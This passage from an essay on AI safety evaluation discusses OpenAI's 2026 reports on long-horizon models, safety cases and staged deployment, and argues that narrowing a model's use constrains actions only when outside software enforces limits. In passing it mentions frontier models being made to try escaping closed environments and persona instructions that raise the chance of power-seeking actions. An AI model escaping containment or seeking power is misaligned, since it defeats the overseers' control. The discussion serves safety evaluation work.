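OpenAI's publications from 2026 increasingly define test conditions by what a model can reach rather than by what people ask it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. Task length was missing from the earlier test conditions, much as fog was missing from Sahu and Carlan's data.

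In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. While an aircraft's ODD stays the same during testing, the list of things an AI model might do can grow during the training that the safety case is supposed to cover.

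OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in closed environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and public release. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out of the closed environment.

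These stages are a workable way to divide testing, because a team can tell whether a model has internet access far more easily than whether it has met every kind of request. But the stages don't determine how many tasks, languages or lengths to test within each one.

### Whether narrowing the use restores a domain

Safety cases seem to assume that a system's use has limits. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain tasks. A developer could therefore narrow the users and tasks until the domain is small enough to test.

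A shop might use a language model to handle refunds. The model reads the customer's message and chooses to refuse, to refund or to pass the case to an employee. One requirement might be that the shop never refunds an order more than 30 days old. The shop's database contains the order date, so a line of ordinary code can block late refunds whatever the customer writes. For this requirement, testers then only need to check that line and can ignore the 10^500 possible messages.

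The argument fails if the shop merely instructs the model to discuss only refunds. Customers can still type anything, and the instruction is itself an input that may affect the model's behaviour. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 such instructions, giving a model different jobs and personalities, because any of them might make it more likely to choose harmful actions such as seeking power. A shop therefore can't assume that its narrow assistant is at least as safe as the general model.

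Those who think general use cannot be narrowed can also point out that people value these models for handling requests that nobody planned for. A laboratory that sells access to other companies doesn't know all their uses, and an assistant that could only pick from three actions would not be a general assistant. Even the refund model's input domain becomes open again if the model writes its own replies, because a requirement such as "never give dangerous medical advice" then applies to every message a customer could send.

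Narrowing therefore works for requirements about actions if software outside the model enforces the limits, but it hardly works for requirements about free text. An agent's actions are often more dangerous than its text, and developers can restrict many of them without making the model less general in conversation. AISI has drawn a similar lesson from its 122 runs. It is adding detailed network controls to its cyber tests and will require evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.
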